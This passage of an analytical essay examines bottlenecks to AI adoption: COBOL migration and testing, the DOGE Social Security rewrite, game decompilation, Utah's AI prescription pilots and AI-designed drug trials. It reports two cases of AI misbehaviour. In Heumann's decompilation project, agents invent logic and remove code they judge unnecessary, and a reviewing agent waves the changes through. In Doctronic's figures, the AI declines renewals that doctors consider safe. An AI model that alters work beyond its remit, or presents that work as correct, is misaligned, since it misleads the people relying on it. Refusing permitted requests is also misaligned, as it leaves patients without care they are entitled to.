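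The model dated from early 2026 and had only one attempt, so a current agent with feedback would probably do better. But the feedback has to come from someone who knows the missing rule. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes a project in which consultants used AI to reconstruct an old system's specification, then reviewed it with administrators and users to confirm what the system was supposed to do. The consultants never learned whether the method would work on the whole system, because the client gave the contract to another supplier.

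Migration is easier for a company that understands its own code and already has good tests. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39 migrations that three developers carried out in twelve months. A language model generated 74 per cent of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's trial showed. Even if this one is right, the model generated about three-quarters of the changes but saved only half the time. A likely reason, given in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), is that the total also includes finding the places to change, reviewing the changes and rolling them out, and people there review AI-written code just as they review any other.

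### Testing against the old program

*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) points out that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. Teams therefore usually run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. This can miss a small error if none of the chosen inputs triggers it.

*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives an example with a simplified income tax. The COBOL program charges 24 per cent on incomes in its third band, up to and including $191,950, and 32 per cent above that. A translation that replaces "less than or equal to" with "less than" still gives the right tax on incomes of $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000, which a tester might well try. At exactly $191,950 it charges $61,424 instead of $46,068.

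Blain's company makes a tool that searches for such cases mathematically. It translates COBOL into Python, a modern language, and looks for any input *x* within a set range for which

COBOL(*x*) ≠ Python(*x*)

If a solver shows that no such *x* exists, the two programs give the same result for every input in the range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of COBOL that leaves out rounding, among other things. When Blain checked an August 2026 version of the tool against a real COBOL compiler, 24 of 49 "proved" programs gave a different result. The tool also could not fully model any of the 75 programs in two public collections of business software. A language model working without the tool failed on 54 of 94 programs, though this count includes translations that the tool could not check.

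American Express has tried ordinary testing on a much larger scale. In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) converted a COBOL program of 33,429 lines into Java, a newer language. The program resembled one in production, but this was an experiment, not a live migration. The team used no existing test data, so AI agents helped to invent some. Each of the 849 test cases consists of starting values and a list of the replies that databases and other programs would give. The team ran each case repeatedly on a copy of the COBOL program to check that the result was stable, then ran it on the Java version. When the two disagreed, an agent made repairs and ran the tests again. The tests exposed 61 defects in the Java, and after the repairs the two versions agreed on all 849 cases. The final round of checks took about 12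 minutes.

To test how reliable this agreement was as evidence, Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 errors in the Java, one at a time. The tests caught 47.6 per cent of them. They caught every deleted file write in the code they reached, but no errors in rounding or precision, which is alarming in a program that handles money. The test cases rarely contained values for which rounding changes the result. Agents could presumably write cases that do, so this gap may close. The tests also covered only runs that ended successfully, and for some output files they checked only that the program had written a record, not what it contained.

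Better tests would still not settle whether the new program should reproduce the old one's mistakes. Suppose a benefits program has underpaid one group of widows since 1994. A faithful translation would keep underpaying them, while correcting the error would change their payments and might commit the agency to decades of arrears. In their July paper, Ferenczi and colleagues chose to reproduce the old behaviour, faults included, because the people who maintain the new program would otherwise have to investigate every difference. They acknowledged that this shows the new program is compatible with the old one, not that it is correct, and they did not claim that their tests were enough to approve a migration.

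Institutions often run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one, which can take a long time because some calculations happen only once a year. An institution that has kept its old inputs can shorten the wait by replaying past years through both programs, but somebody has to let the agents work with real people's records. Somebody also has to approve the switch. After TSB's failure, a British regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620.

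### The plan to rewrite Social Security's software

In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, was forming a team to move the US Social Security Administration off COBOL within months, according to Kelly's WIRED article *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*. Kelly warned that a safe rewrite would take years. The agency has more than 60 million lines of COBOL by its own count, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025), roughly 1,800 times as much as American Express converted in its experiment.

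A former senior technologist at the Social Security Administration told WIRED that the agency's code issues Social Security numbers, manages payments and calculates what each person should receive. Kelly added in the article that even minor changes could cause failures to spread from one program to another. DOGE would probably have needed generative AI to meet its deadline for modernising the code. Jaquith (2025), a former government technologist, predicted in the column *Musk's Folly* that the project would fail because similar modernisations had a poor record.

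The size of the code alone does not rule out such a plan, because many agents can work on separate programs at once and the models of late 2026 are much better than those of March 2025. Establishing what the programs are supposed to do is harder, and so is testing them together, since an error in one program may appear only in the output of another.

It is unclear what became of the rewrite. The original deadline passed long ago, but the idea may still have support at the agency. ProPublica's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* describes members of the DOGE team taking permanent jobs there, including the top technology posts.

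The agency has also lost many of the people who could have helped. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute critical of the cuts, counts more than 7,500 departures in the Trump administration's first year. By January 2026 the agency had fewer employees than at any time since 1967, according to the institute's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. An agent can draft a list of rules from the code, but the people likely to know which rules matter in practice are the staff who handle unusual claims. If many of them have left, confirming the rules will take longer, even with a good agent.

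### Video games, where a computer can check the answer

Hobbyists have moved much faster with video games. They practise *decompilation*, recreating a program's source code from the finished version that customers run. A game of moderate size used to take a team of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that decomp.dev, a website that hosted tools for such projects and tracked their progress, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

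TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of this speed to a strict automatic test. In a "matching" decompilation, the new source code must compile with the original tools into a file identical to the original, byte for byte. An agent can therefore keep trying for hours without a person checking its work. AI also had a head start, since volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these games.

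*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a decompilation project that at first lacked a suitable test. After a month, Heumann's AI agents had decompiled about 80 per cent of a first-person shooter, and the game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. Agents had invented some of the logic and removed parts that they judged unnecessary. A reviewing agent approved these changes because it accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments. Heumann concluded that he had never properly defined correctness and needed an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. When Tom's Hardware published *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83 per cent of the game's functions matched the original byte for byte.

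Two identical files behave identically on every input when run on the same machine, which is a much stronger guarantee than agreement on 849 test cases. A bank that moves from COBOL to Java cannot compare files this way, because the new file has to be different. It can compare only what the two programs do. TechSpot expects agents to do well at this too, for instance on a bank's batch jobs, which process many records in one run. A crash could also do more harm here than in a rebuilt game, which the player can restart, because someone could miss a pension payment.

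### Whether the barrier falls or moves

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published a blog post about using Claude Code to understand COBOL, and IBM, which sells the mainframe computers that run much of it, lost $40 billion in market value. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* connects the two events. Investors apparently expected old software to stop being a barrier. Rosenbaum, whose company sells rival tools, replies that a modernisation project needs every rule in the old code, not just most of them.

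The investors were partly right. Reading and translating old code used to cost too much for many projects to go ahead. An attempt at twelve features for $50 changes that, even if the team has to redo a third of the work. Agents have also begun to take over verification. They helped write the missing tests at American Express, so it would be a mistake to assume that people will always have to do the checking.

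The remaining work is smaller but harder to speed up. Someone has to grant access to real records, decide which old faults to keep and take responsibility for the switch. Better models help only indirectly, by giving that person better evidence. So the obstacle seems to have changed from translating the code to verifying the result and taking responsibility for it, which may well be a smaller obstacle. A bank that badly wants to migrate could settle these matters in weeks, but an agency probably could not if it has to ask its lawyers, and perhaps the legislature, whether a payment rule from 1994 was lawful.

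### Leaving the old system in place

Instead of migrating an old COBOL program, an institution can have an AI agent use it as a clerk does, by reading its screens and typing into its forms. Companies have long done something similar with scripts that repeat a fixed series of clicks, but these tend to break when a screen changes. An agent is more likely to cope with a new layout or an unusual case.

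With this approach, nobody has to first find the rules in the code behind the forms. Many of the rules that Claude Code missed in the shopping-mall system were in that code, but an agent that fills in the forms triggers them automatically. For example, a purchase request that it enters would still go to the manager for approval.

The agent bypasses the migration, but the institution still has to give it a login and decide what it may do. The agent could also make mistakes that the old program would not detect, such as a payment to the wrong person on a form that only rejects impossible dates. Clerks make such mistakes too, but an agent could make thousands of them overnight. A careful institution would limit the number of transactions or have people check a sample, and human review could then become the bottleneck again.

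The old program also still limits what the institution can do. An agent that works through the program's screens cannot normally change how an overnight run calculates a benefit, so when the legislature changes the formula, someone still has to edit the COBOL. The approach works best where the delay comes from looking things up and copying them between systems that do not connect. If it works well, agencies have less reason to replace the old system, and some may keep their COBOL longer because of AI.

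## AI that prescribes medicine, with and without permission

American law allows only licensed professionals to write prescriptions, so a clinic cannot decide for itself to let an AI system do it, even if the system were better than most doctors at choosing drugs. AI has nevertheless entered medical decisions. Utah has permitted this by agreeing not to enforce some of its rules against particular companies, and many doctors and patients have started asking chatbots for advice without anyone's permission.

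### How Utah sets a rule aside

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company that thinks a state rule blocks a useful product can ask the office for a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, which relaxes or suspends that rule for one product and a limited time. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. In medicine, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

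The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct when the company's AI authorises a prescription renewal, as long as the company keeps to the terms, but the agreement doesn't give the AI a licence.

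This bypass has the government's authority, like the Brazilian service centres. A pharmacist can fill the prescription because the state allows it.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Doctronic's AI may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The original list of nearly 200 medicines covers common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, which have a high risk of abuse.

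A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any recent change in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can send the renewal to a pharmacy. If they don't, or if they conflict, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

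Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI starts treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with acne can get a first prescription through an app without visiting a doctor. The AI works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can choose only from topical treatments that doctors have approved in advance. The pilot excludes severe acne.

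In both pilots, supervision is meant to loosen in three stages.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients, in the original plan | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10 per cent of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |

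The state has since made it harder for Doctronic to leave the first stage. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can move on, and the office still has to agree. The office's general description of pilots like Nolla's is also stricter than the stages in the table. Under it, two doctors must approve each early prescription, and review loosens only after doctors and the AI agree at least 95 per cent of the time, with no missed safety stops.

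Acne is a sensible place to begin, since a badly chosen cream usually does little harm. For the same reason, success with acne would be weak evidence that an AI should choose heart drugs. Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide care without human review.

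### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions during the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 per cent of cases, and reviewers thought it was too cautious in 31 per cent of these.

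Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would hesitate over 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22. The AI would also hold back 87 requests that a doctor considered safe. The 22 matter most for the later stages, when renewals go to the pharmacy before any doctor sees them.

Some of these disagreements are ordinary differences between doctors. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risk. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might never learn of it. The state has started an independent review.

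The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a serious harm, the highest true rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that result comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*

If none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. With 1,250 patients and no serious harm, the upper limit falls to 0.24 per cent, or 24 people in every 10,000.

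About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

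The evidence before launch was weaker. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of them. Officials said this helped them decide to proceed, according to Medical Economics (2026). But treating a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills first. The first stage partly meets his objection by collecting that data while a doctor still approves every renewal. The objection will be stronger if the state loosens supervision before the independent review is finished.

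### Who answers for a mistake

The waiver protects Doctronic from the licensing division, but anyone harmed by a renewal can still sue the company. Doctronic has also promised to cover any claims against the licensing division and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office requires companies in these pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to set aside their own funds, and Doctronic has bought such insurance.

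The doctor's position is less clear. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the office says that these doctors' licensing standards are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided that they have no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, a doctor could therefore be named on thousands of decisions they never saw, with little risk to their licence.

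That leaves the company and its insurer with the strongest reasons to prevent mistakes. This could work quite well, since an insurer that keeps paying claims will raise its price or withdraw. It works less well when nobody connects the harm to the prescription renewal. If a patient on a blood thinner bleeds to death from an ulcer, the death may look like an ordinary case of a known side effect.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines and regulates medical devices, which can include software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its AI is a medical device and, if so, whether the pilot needed the FDA's permission before starting. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves the company to obtain any federal permits. Doctronic's executives regard their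 AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA.

The FDA has so far shown little interest in intervening. It said in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it had earlier described the Utah programme as outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's commentary. Utah was able to move quickly partly because the FDA chose not to act, and a later administration might intervene.

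### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. His medical objection is that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. A blood thinner that was safe in January may be dangerous after a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, has also warned against treating renewals as routine.

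Supporters of the pilots suspect that doctors are protecting their income. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, attributes the resistance mainly to economic interests and worries about jobs. Doctors have such interests, but this doesn't make Smith wrong about ulcers. Doctronic gives a better reply in its proposal to the state, where it says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may be safer than existing practice, even if it is less safe than a careful appointment. The published figures can't settle this, because they compare the AI with doctors who knew they were reviewing it.

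Utah has since formed a working group with the board, which now gives feedback on new proposals. The state could legally have left the board out, but it evidently decided it needed the board's cooperation.

Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that prohibits the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and other supporting work. A company could therefore get a supervised trial in one state and a fine in another for the same product, regardless of its quality. But such a law can't easily stop someone in Chicago from telling a general-purpose chatbot about their depression.

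### Use that nobody approved

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, bases its reply to them on such informal use. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they looked only at the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads.

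Narayanan and Kapoor's examples come mostly from an older kind of AI. Before a hospital could use a sepsis predictor, its medical director had to approve the purchase, technicians had to connect it to the hospital's records, and doctors had to attend training. A doctor can use a language model without any of these steps, by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether anything is missing. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco area, says that he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly do so. On this view, AI fits easily into existing work because people can consult it much as they would an assistant, often against their employer's policy.

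The essay also argues against measuring adoption by working hours. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed how people shop. Similarly, a single exchange with a chatbot can change a diagnosis.

The essay's main figure for medicine is weaker than its argument. The figure comes from a survey, probably from 2024, in which 76 per cent of doctors who already used language models for some purpose used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It doesn't show what share of all doctors use ChatGPT this way. The doctor's report about his colleagues is more direct evidence, but it comes from an area with unusually many AI enthusiasts.

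By the time Doctronic applied to Utah for a waiver, it had handled more than 14 million chats in about two years through a free service that was anonymous by default. The company could already discuss people's symptoms with them without a waiver, and needed one only to send prescription renewals to the pharmacy.

The best recent study of unapproved AI use covers safety-critical work outside medicine. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about *shadow AI*, which is staff use of AI tools outside their organisation's controls.

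Managers at 26 of the 27 organisations said that staff were using unapproved AI tools. The other organisation had blocked such tools soon after ChatGPT appeared. One participant estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of staff used them. People mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and help with code. They often had practical reasons, such as databases from the 1980s or planning cycles of four or five years that left no money for an approved tool. Some staff kept using unapproved tools even when their employer supplied an approved one, usually Microsoft Copilot. Several managers doubted that bans would work, because people could switch to their own phones, where nobody could monitor them.

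The known incidents were fairly minor. Staff had put engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and, in one case, personal information into public chatbots. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents or any unapproved use in safety-critical operations, but managers may not know about an agent that an engineer has set up quietly. The study also did not cover hospitals, where staff may behave differently.

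### What the licence still controls

The AI Futures Project appears to be right that AI advice spreads quickly without approval, even in closely regulated industries. But the advice doesn't give anyone new authority. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still has to sign the prescription, and a patient whose chatbot correctly recommends a blood thinner still has to find someone licensed to prescribe it. At the Australian organisations, one participant explained that only a few well-trained people could access the sensitive systems, whatever other staff did with ChatGPT.

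As long as a doctor has to make each decision, informal advice from AI might improve every one of them, but the number of patients the doctor can see still depends mostly on the doctor's hours. Formal permission for AI to make some decisions itself could remove that limit. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, imagines doctors handing over enough routine work to manage thousands more patients each.

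A doctor's signature may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. If a tired doctor accepts whatever the chatbot suggests, the AI has in effect made the decision, even though the doctor is still the prescriber on paper. Surveys that count users don't measure how often this happens. Utah's pilots are safer than informal use in one respect, because somebody records the disagreements and reports them to the state. When a doctor privately follows bad advice from a chatbot, there may be no record that AI was involved.

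Some medical decisions don't need a signature. A patient needs a prescription to start a blood thinner but can stop taking it on a chatbot's advice, or follow its advice to wait until Monday to get chest pain checked. Patients can bypass the medical system for these decisions, and the effect on health, good or bad, may be larger than that of Utah's pilots because so many more people are involved.

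Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore holds up fairly well for decisions that AI makes alone, but poorly for decisions that it influences. If hospitals are slow to let AI make decisions alone, that would do little to refute the AI Futures Project's larger forecast, which depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

### From supervised exception to ordinary practice

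Utah gave Doctronic permission quickly. The company approached the state roughly five months before the public launch, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The first stage of supervision has taken much longer than the negotiations.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the creation of the AI office to the first medical agreement | About 17 months |
| From Doctronic's first approach to a signed agreement | Two to three months |
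| From the agreement to the launch | About two months |
| Doctor approves every renewal | More than six months, and still under way in July 2026 |
| Doctor reviews renewals afterwards | Not yet begun in July 2026 |
| Permanent change to the rules | Still to come |

Doctronic's founders had hoped to serve tens of thousands of patients in the first year. At that rate, the company would have reached the original target of 250 in less than two weeks. Either far fewer patients came than the founders hoped, or the state was slow to let the company move on. The tougher rule about groups of medicines suggests the state was at least partly responsible for the delay. AI can complete a renewal in minutes, but it hasn't shortened this period of supervision. A better model might satisfy the reviewers sooner, though some side effects would still take months to appear.

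The legislature or the licensing agency would have to change the rule itself before AI prescribing could become ordinary practice in Utah. The office says it can extend a pilot twice, for a maximum of three years, although Doctronic's agreement mentions only one extension. Officials have suggested four possible permanent systems to the medical board. An AI could work under a collaborating doctor, or it could earn something like a doctor's licence after an FDA evaluation and a monitored "digital residency". The third system would rely on structured clinical trials, and the fourth on continuous monitoring of each model as it changes. The licence would be the largest change, because prescriptions might no longer need to be in a doctor's name.

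Any of these would need better evidence of benefit than Utah has now, enough qualified people to examine the applicants, and probably a clearer position from the FDA. The state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. Human review could become the bottleneck at this stage too, before the AI has treated anyone.

Even a permanent rule would apply only in Utah. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. But a company that wants to operate nationally may have to negotiate state by state. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute. If enough states passed similar laws, each new company could apply under a standing rule instead of negotiating its own exception.

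## Testing new drugs designed with AI

Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions in Utah only for medicines that have already passed *clinical trials*, which are tests in people. These trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 checks for harm in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tries the drug on a limited number of patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. AI can now design a promising drug much faster than chemists could before, but the new drug still has to go through these trials.

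Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much difference faster design makes. AI chose the protein it acts on and designed the molecule. No earlier drug of this kind had reached Phase 3, according to the 2026 review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. The disease scars and gradually stiffens the lungs, and about half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

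### From a target to a first result

A drug's *target* is the molecule in the body that it acts on. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software searched for a target for treating fibrosis. The software combined data on gene activity in patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of scientific papers, trial records and grant applications. Insilico had tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies later pursued. The software's first choice was a protein called TNIK, which nobody had studied as a way to treat fibrosis.

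A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early versions bound tightly to the protein, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. Insilico Medicine says it made fewer than 80 molecules in all. The work took about 18 months, from choosing the target in 2019 to choosing a drug candidate in February 2021. The first volunteer took the drug nine months later, according to a company announcement on Kyodo News PR Wire.

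Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the Phase 2a trial, which enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Three groups of 18 took different doses for 12 weeks and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who had which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rarer ones.

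The trial also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost 20.3 (−116.1 to 75.6). The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review. But the groups were tiny, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between drug and placebo anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 250 millilitres. Single readings can also be erratic. In two patients, the figure changed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment.

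The result was encouraging but didn't establish that the drug works. Insilico decided to skip Phase 2b, a larger Phase 2 trial, and go straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. In July 2026, the company announced the start of the Phase 3 trial.

The same month, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reported the company's own timetable, in which the first patient would enrol in September 2026 and approval would come four years later. The table combines these dates with those of the earlier stages.

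| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 2019 – February 2021 | 18 |
| Further animal tests and preparation for human trials | February – November 2021 | 9 |
| Tests in healthy volunteers and preparation for Phase 2 | November 2021 – April 2023 | 17 |
| Phase 2a | April 2023 – August 2024 | 16 |
| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 – September 2026 | 25 |
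| Recruiting for Phase 3 (planned) | September 2026 – November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients and analysing results (planned) | November 2028 – December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application (planned) | December 2029 – March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulator's review (planned) | March – September 2030 | 6 |

The total is 133 months, or about eleven years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work up to the point of finding a drug candidate, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

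### Biological and administrative waiting

Some of this time depends on how fast the disease progresses. Lung scarring worsens slowly, so a trial has to run long enough for untreated patients to get measurably worse. Each Phase 3 patient will therefore take the drug or the placebo for 52 weeks, on top of the 12 weeks that Phase 2a patients needed. The two periods add up to about 15 months, or 11 per cent of the total. Animal studies and the short trials in volunteers add more time. A better AI model can't speed up the disease, but it might find an earlier sign that a patient's lungs will decline.

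The administrative part includes the application, the review and probably much of the gap between the trials. During that two-year gap, Insilico published its results, obtained a breakthrough therapy designation in China and listed its shares in Hong Kong. It is unclear how much of the gap came from raising money, planning the trial or dealing with regulators. The formal review should take only six months, so regulation delays the drug mainly by requiring the trials.

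The speed of recruitment depends partly on biology and partly on administration. The disease is uncommon, with about 7 new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States, and not every patient qualifies or wants to risk getting a placebo. The number of hospitals also matters. Phase 2a recruited its 71 patients in nine months. At the same rate per site, the roughly 50 sites that Insilico expects to need for Phase 3 would recruit 320 patients in about 18 months, not the planned 26. With 100 sites, recruitment might take nine months, if the company could pay for them and find enough specialists.

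A trial needs more patients to detect rare harms. By the same rule of thumb that applied to Utah's pilots, if none of 320 patients suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. Some of the 320 will take the placebo, so Phase 3 will be even less likely to detect a rare harm. Regulators can keep watching for harm after approval, but by then ordinary patients are at risk.

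### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that AI speeds up a share *f* of the total time by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The first term in the brackets is the time taken by the steps AI doesn't speed up, and the second is the time the other steps still take after AI has sped them up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run with extra processors.

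If AI makes 30 per cent of the work 100 times faster, then *f* = 0.3 and *s* = 100. The sum in brackets is 0.7 + 0.003 = 0.703, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast. A ten-year project would still take about seven years. Making *s* infinite would save less than two more weeks.

Applying the formula to rentosertib requires an estimate of how long its discovery would have taken without AI. *TechBio 3.0* gives three to five years as the industry standard, so four years is a reasonable guess. If the later stages had taken the same time as they do now, the whole schedule would have been 163 months, with discovery making up 29 per cent of it. AI made discovery 2.7 times faster, so the formula gives an overall speedup of about 1.2 times. The two and a half years saved matter a great deal to people with a disease this deadly, but the schedule still takes about eleven years.

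Speeding up discovery further would now help even less, because discovery takes only 14 per cent of the present schedule. If AI had designed rentosertib in an afternoon, the whole process would have been 1.16 times as fast. Insilico has already reduced the average time it takes to find a drug candidate to about 13 months, which would shorten an eleven-year schedule by five months.

### Amodei on the limits to intelligence

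The formula measures how long one drug takes. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei of Anthropic focused on the world's total medical progress. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked how far biology would advance in the following five to ten years.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei used an idea from economics to argue that extra intelligence is worth little where something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He listed five such limits. Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even clever theorists can't choose between theories until somebody builds a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits restrict what people may do or are willing to do.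 Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expected most of these limits to loosen over time, though not the laws of physics. AI might develop cell experiments to replace slower animal experiments, help build instruments to collect missing data, or improve the clinical trial system. It might also help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, which would bypass existing institutions with a government's permission. He concluded that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

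Amodei's forecast can be true even if every drug still takes years to test, because a thousand research teams working in parallel can produce a thousand drugs in the time one team needs for one. But if each drug took eleven years, as rentosertib is expected to, almost none would reach patients within his five to ten years. The forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as more of them, and Amodei assumed roughly one year per drug from start to finish.

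### Making the slow share smaller

Amodei's reason for expecting shorter trials is that most of today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. A standard approximation for the number of patients *n* needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16·(*σ*/*δ*)²

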